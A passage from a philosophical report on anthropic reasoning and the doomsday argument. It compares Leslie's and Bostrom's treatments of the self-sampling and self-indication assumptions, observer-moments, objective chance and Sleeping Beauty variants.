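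More of Leslie's claim holds up than Bostrom's verdict on the two-groups case suggests. If all hundred women learn the names of their groups, those in Heads should be 95 per cent confident that Heads is the larger group, and those in Tails only 5 per cent confident of this. They differ in the same way as the bookie and the group do. Whether one woman knows a truth that another doesn't depends on whether "I am in the Heads group" counts as a truth of the relevant kind.

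Bostrom discussed an example, adapted from the philosopher John Perry, in which two people with amnesia are lost on different floors of the Stanford library. From the books they have learned every fact about the world except which of the two they are. When one of them finds a map marked "You are here", he learns which one he is, even though he already knew that one lost reader was on that floor. If Leslie meant that observers can disagree without either lacking a fact of the kind in the books, he was right. But this is much less paradoxical than requiring two people with exactly the same evidence to disagree.

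Bostrom described the bookie case in purely physical terms to show that SSA doesn't give observers' minds a special power to reveal how coins land. A brain called Alpha remembers having been in certain states, then learns that the brain with that history carries the label "bookie". Alpha's credence in heads should fall to 2/13. It would fall by the same amount if a ball were drawn at random from an urn containing one ball for each existing brain, and the ball turned out to be the bookie's.

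The comparison shows that the arithmetic is ordinary, but only the urn involves a physical random draw. Bostrom acknowledged this difference but replied that it came with SSA, his starting assumption, and was not a new problem. In the 1999 draft he also asked whether your reference class includes future people if the laws of physics have not yet determined whether they will exist. He left the question open, and Leslie's concession about indeterminism depends on the answer.

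### The entrant and the insurer again

If the entrant and the insurer were both right, as Leslie thought, they should be eager to trade. For 50 cents, the entrant could sell the insurer a promise that his estate would pay her a dollar if he died. He would value the promise at about three cents and she at about 90, so both would expect to gain.

Bostrom's method gives a different result. Suppose that the insurer and the entrants in the three-batch game are the only people who ever exist. By my calculation, under SSA the insurer should be about 70 per cent confident that the first throw is fatal, because she is far more likely to be the insurer in a world of 11 people than in one of 1,111. An entrant who doesn't know his batch should put the chance of a fatal first throw at about 2.5 per cent. Yet once the insurer allows for how many policies she would sell in each outcome, both arrive at the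 same fair premium, about 7.3 per cent of the payout.

They would also agree in that game if both used SIA, and in the unlimited game if both used SSA. Leslie was right that the entrant and the insurer can reasonably hold different credences about the dice. But one gets 1/36 and the other 90 per cent only if they reason by different rules, and nothing in the two-groups case supports that.

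## Anthropic Bias (2002) and the objections made since

Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, adopted much of Leslie's defence of the doomsday argument, including the emerald example, and spent a chapter on objections that he thought failed. One is that a Cro-Magnon man could have used the argument and would have been wrong. Bostrom answered that if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans who will ever live, nine in ten will be right.

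Bostrom disagreed with Leslie about the reference class. Leslie had said that you could choose the class to suit your question, provided you adjusted your prior to match. For example, counting only people born in the same week as you or later makes you extraordinarily early if humanity lasts another century, which seems to suggest that humanity would have ended that week. Leslie replied that the prior probability of humanity ending that week is so tiny that nothing alarming follows.

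Bostrom showed that this doesn't work in general. Suppose you give a prior of 25 per cent to the hypothesis that humanity will end before 2100, and assume that knowledge of who discovered the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as humanity does. You could count all humans, or only those who know who made the discovery. Suppose, for illustration, that a later end means ten times as many humans in total but a hundred times as many who know. Counting all humans raises the probability of an end before 2100 from 25 to 77 per cent, while counting only those who know raises it to 97. Both results come from the same prior and evidence, so you can't accept both.

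The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to the self-sampling assumption (SSA). He regards it as an empirical claim about the process that produces our observations, so evidence can count against it, and he thinks nothing we know about human births resembles a random draw from the whole of history. But Bostrom does not take SSA to describe such a process. In his dungeon example, prisoners guess the colour of their cells, of which ninety are blue and ten are red. Each prisoner should be 90 per cent confident that his cell is blue, even if the laws of nature settled long ago who would be where.

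That is a good answer for the dungeon, where the number of prisoners is fixed and none of them knows his place. But if SSA is only a rule for setting credences, no fact about births can support it either, and we have to judge it by the credences it produces, some of which are very strange.

### Eve, Adam and a quantum device

In one of Bostrom's cases, Adam and Eve are the first two humans. They know that if Eve conceives, they will have billions of descendants, and that otherwise nobody else will ever live. On ordinary biological grounds, the risk of pregnancy is about one in two. A serpent tells them not to worry, because the probability of being among the first two people is less than one in a billion if billions will live, but 1 if nobody else will. Under SSA, Eve should therefore put her risk of pregnancy at less than about one in a billion, however much she knows about human reproduction.

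Leslie did not accept this. He told Bostrom that Eve should take the risk seriously because the world is indeterministic, and that reasoning with SSA works smoothly only where the relevant part of the future is "as good as determined". In a 2008 article on infinitely long afterlives, he again held that indeterminism may prevent doomsday-type arguments from supporting a strongly pessimistic conclusion.

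Bostrom thought that determinism was irrelevant, though he offered little argument for this. He did point out that we can ask what SSA would imply if Eve knew her world was deterministic. Leslie would then have to agree with the serpent, even though Eve would know no more than before about whether she was going to conceive. Eckhardt raised the same difficulty with his example of recorded dice.

Another case makes the conflict with objective chance explicit. Joe is alone in the universe and has a quantum device that shows one of ten digits, each with a chance of 1/10. If it shows anything but zero, a second machine makes ten thousand clones of him. If it shows zero, the second machine is destroyed and Joe will have been the only observer ever. Joe knows all this. Under SSA, his credence in zero before he runs the device should be:

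P(zero | I am the first observer) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/10,001) ≈ 0.999

Quantum physics gives the same outcome a chance of 10 per cent, and the Principal Principle seems to require Joe to assign it that probability. Bostrom replied that the principle has always had an exception for "inadmissible" information. For example, if you have already seen how a coin landed, you should ignore the chance it had beforehand. He counted Joe's knowledge of his own place among observers as inadmissible, since objective chances summarise facts about the world that leave out who or where you are.

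This makes SSA consistent with the Principal Principle, but it doesn't make Joe's confidence reasonable. Someone who has seen the coin has information that depends on how it landed, whereas Joe would know he was the first observer whatever digit the device went on to show. The only reason to count his position as evidence about the digit is SSA, which is the rule in dispute. If a great many Joes ran such devices in one universe, about one in ten would get a zero, and under SSA each of them should expect a zero with a probability of about 10 per cent. As with the bookie, SSA gives probabilities that differ from the chances only where there is no run of similar trials to check them against.

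Bostrom had more success against the charge that SSA gives people magical powers. In the example, Adam is tired of hunting and resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past his cave that morning. The prior probability of the deer coming is one in ten thousand, but under SSA Adam should be nearly certain that it will. Bostrom argued that Adam would be rational to expect the deer but almost certainly wrong. An observer outside Adam's reference class would keep to one in ten thousand, and so should we, since we know that many people were born after Adam. Adam's resolution would give him a reason to expect the deer without causing it to come, much as a falling barometer is a sign of rain but doesn't cause it.

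SSA therefore doesn't imply magic, but it still implies that Adam should rest and wait for the deer. Bostrom found this kind of advice "deeply counterintuitive" and decided to look for a better rule.

### Observer-moments

His new rule divides each person's life into brief segments, which he called observer-moments. Under this rule, a person should reason as if their present observer-moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in its reference class. This allows one person to use different reference classes at different times.

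The effect is easiest to see with the machine that makes ten people on heads and one on tails. Suppose that everyone spends an hour not knowing whether they were the first person made, and then an hour knowing. If all these hours belong to one reference class, learning that you were first lowers your credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/11, as before. But if the hours in which somebody knows that they were first form a separate class, that class contains exactly one hour whether the coin lands heads or tails. Finding yourself in that hour is then no evidence about the coin, and your credence stays at 1/2. This removes the doomsday shift, the serpent's advice and Joe's confidence without using SIA.

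This raises a problem that Bostrom doesn't fully solve. Earlier in the book he defended the shift with a coherence argument like the one in Leslie's amnesia case. He later withdrew it, arguing that a person who learns her number also loses the information that she is in a moment of not knowing it. That is true, but it is hard to see why the loss should affect her credence about the coin.

A bookmaker could also take advantage of her. During the first hour, her credence in heads, conditional on her having been first, is 1/11. She should therefore be willing to sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, with the sale void if she was not first. If she was first, her credence an hour later is 1/2, so she should be willing to buy the ticket back for 49 cents, which leaves her 39 cents poorer however the coin landed.

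The narrowest possible reference class would contain only moments that you can't tell apart from your own. Bostrom rejected it because a sufficiently vast universe will contain, for any value of a physical constant, a few deluded observers who seem to measure that value. With the narrowest class, your observations could not favor a theory on which nearly everyone sees what you see over one on which only the deluded do. A legitimate class must therefore include some people whose evidence differs from yours, but a class that includes everyone would make the serpent's argument correct.

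Between these limits, Bostrom suspected that reasonable people could choose differently, much as they can begin with different priors. The doomsday argument works only for those who put themselves in the same class as people of the far future, whose beliefs and concerns may be quite unlike ours and whose minds may not even run on brains. Nobody has to choose that class, so he judged the argument "much shakier and hence non-compelling". He thought it was stronger against the idea that vast numbers of people *very like us* are still to come.

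### Cancelling the shift

SIA removes the doomsday shift more directly. If the two histories have 200 billion and 200 trillion people, and the smaller has a prior of 5 per cent, the odds on the smaller start at 1 to 19. Under SIA, your existence favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, so the odds become 1 to 19,000. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, which returns the odds to 1 to 19. The two factors cancel for any totals, because SIA multiplies the probability of each total N by N, and the probability of having your particular rank is 1/N.

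Bostrom credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first using something like this against the doomsday argument, in 1992. He credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with showing in 1994 that the cancellation is exact.

Aliens can cancel the doomsday argument in much the same way, without SIA. Bostrom supposes that you know of a million intelligent species with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion, and that humanity is one of these species. Under SSA, you are a thousand times likelier to be human if humanity is one of the large species, but then a thousand times likelier to have an early rank if it is one of the small ones. The two factors cancel, so your original estimate of humanity's size doesn't change. This depends on knowing what share of species are small. If we have no idea, as is the case, our early rank suggests that short-lived species are more common than we thought,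 and the doomsday argument still applies. Leslie denied that the argument has to take such outsiders into account.

Both Leslie and Bostrom rejected SIA. Bostrom's best-known argument against it is the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. In it, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, one implying a trillion trillion observers in the universe and the other a trillion times as many. Before they can run an experiment to decide between them, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary because the second theory is already a trillion times likelier. Birth rank can't cancel this effect, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the universe. SIA also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers if that hypothesis has any nonzero prior probability, although whether the universe is infinite ought to be a question for astronomers.

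Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories had equal prior probabilities. He replies that perhaps they shouldn't, because a theory may deserve a lower prior in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* discusses this reply.

That would rescue the experiment, but the same penalty can't apply to long human futures. If we also made those futures less probable in proportion to the number of people in them, the penalty would cancel the effect of SIA and the doomsday shift would return in full. Olum needs a reason to treat the size of the universe differently from the length of human history.

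### Starting from the chance of doom

*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* distinguishes chance events from theories about what the chances are. On this view, an outcome of a chance process gets extra weight if it produces more people, but a theory about the process gets no extra weight for implying that there are more people.

Suppose many species like ours each have the same chance of dying out early, after 200 billion members rather than 200 trillion. If you know that this chance is 50 per cent, your early rank should leave your credence in early extinction at 50 per cent. But suppose you think the chance is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 90 per cent. At 10 per cent, most species grow large and only about one person in 900 has a rank as early as yours, compared with about one in 101 at 90 per cent. Your early rank is therefore nearly nine times as likely if the chance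 is 90 per cent, and your credence in early extinction rises from 50 to about 82 per cent.

The paper uses four different priors over every possible value of the chance, each with an average of 50 per cent. The results are about 66, 86, 95 and 97 per cent. They are highest where the prior favours extreme values, and all are below the 99.9 per cent from the usual two-urn calculation.

I think Leslie should have conceded this instead of what he conceded about indeterminism. Whether or not the world is deterministic, we learn nothing about doom from an early rank if we know the chance of doom, but we may learn a good deal if we don't. Northcott, in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, also makes the argument's interest depend partly on uncertainty about the relevant probabilities. The weak point is the special treatment of theories, because anyone who follows Olum and applies SIA to them as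 well gets back to 50 per cent.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, asks when the Principal Principle applies. He answers that known chances fix your credences when your evidence picks out a single person at a single time in every possible world it leaves open. If you know that humanity has an even chance of ending after 100 billion people or after 100 quadrillion, and that you are the 70 billionth, your credence in the early end should be 1/2, because only one person in either history has that rank.

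So before you learned your rank, you should have favoured the later end by about a million to one. This doesn't trouble Thomas, because he thinks we have no firm intuitions about a position as peculiar as knowing nothing about who or when you are. The arithmetic matches SIA, but the justification differs. SIA treats your existence as a discovery, whereas Thomas points out that you may be able to know you exist before looking at any evidence. His general rule is that your credence in being an F, given that you are a G, should be the expected number of Gs that are Fs divided by the expected number of Gs. This ratio gives an entrant to the limited shooting room a risk of 1/36.

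We don't know the objective chance of human extinction, so the rule doesn't settle the matter directly. But Thomas suggests that when people call two outcomes equally likely, they usually take their own place in the world for granted. If so, Leslie's figure of 5 per cent, which he reached by surveying the dangers of the late twentieth century, needed no correction for his birth rank. Leslie would have said that he had left his rank out of the survey. The dispute is over whether an ordinary estimate of risk already takes birth rank into account, and I find Thomas's answer more natural.

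His rule also has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose the larger future would contain a million distant copies of everyone in the smaller one. The rule implies that you should be extremely confident in the larger future, because you couldn't tell which copy you were. Thomas accepts this, although it looks a lot like the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning.

Any answer that starts from the chances also depends on estimating them well. Some writers worry that the historical record makes catastrophes look rarer than they are, since nobody would be here to study a catastrophe that had killed everyone. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the anthropic shadow* that the record is not biased in this way.

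Variants of the doomsday argument may also withstand objections that defeat the original. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) considers one based on importance instead of birth rank. We seem to live at a turning point in history, but it is very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important people who will ever exist, so perhaps few will come after us. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the original's "crucial flaw", though he doesn't think we have to accept its conclusion.

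### Disagreeing after sharing everything

Leslie's hundred women could disagree only while they were apart. Later work on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle raises the possibility that people could still disagree after they meet.

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday only. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. "Thirders", including Thomas, say that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, and "halfers" say 1/2. Bostrom thought either could be right, depending on Beauty's reference class and on who else exists.

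John Pittard argued in *When Beauties Disagree* that halfers must accept that two people can share all their evidence and still rationally disagree. A simple example constructed for this report shows how. Beauty wakes on both days if a coin lands tails, but on only one, picked at random, if it lands heads. A companion wakes on both days regardless and, like Beauty, forgets the first. Suppose they are awake together. The companion was certain to find Beauty awake on tails but had only an even chance of it on heads, so his credence in heads is 1/3. Beauty, if she is a halfer, reasons that she was bound to wake at least once either way, and stays at 1/2. Neither can learn anything from the other that would resolve the disagreement.

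They disagree because each includes only their own waking days in the reference class. If each counts both people's waking days, there are three if the coin lands heads, one of them Beauty's, and four if it lands tails, two of them Beauty's. Beauty and her companion then both have a credence of 2/5 in heads.

Bostrom's no-betting result depended on a shared reference class, but his later theory lets people choose different ones. This permits a stronger observer-relativity than his reply to Leslie allowed, because Sleeping Beauty and her companion can assign different probabilities to the same coin toss while sitting in the same room. Under Thomas's rule, both should say 1/3.
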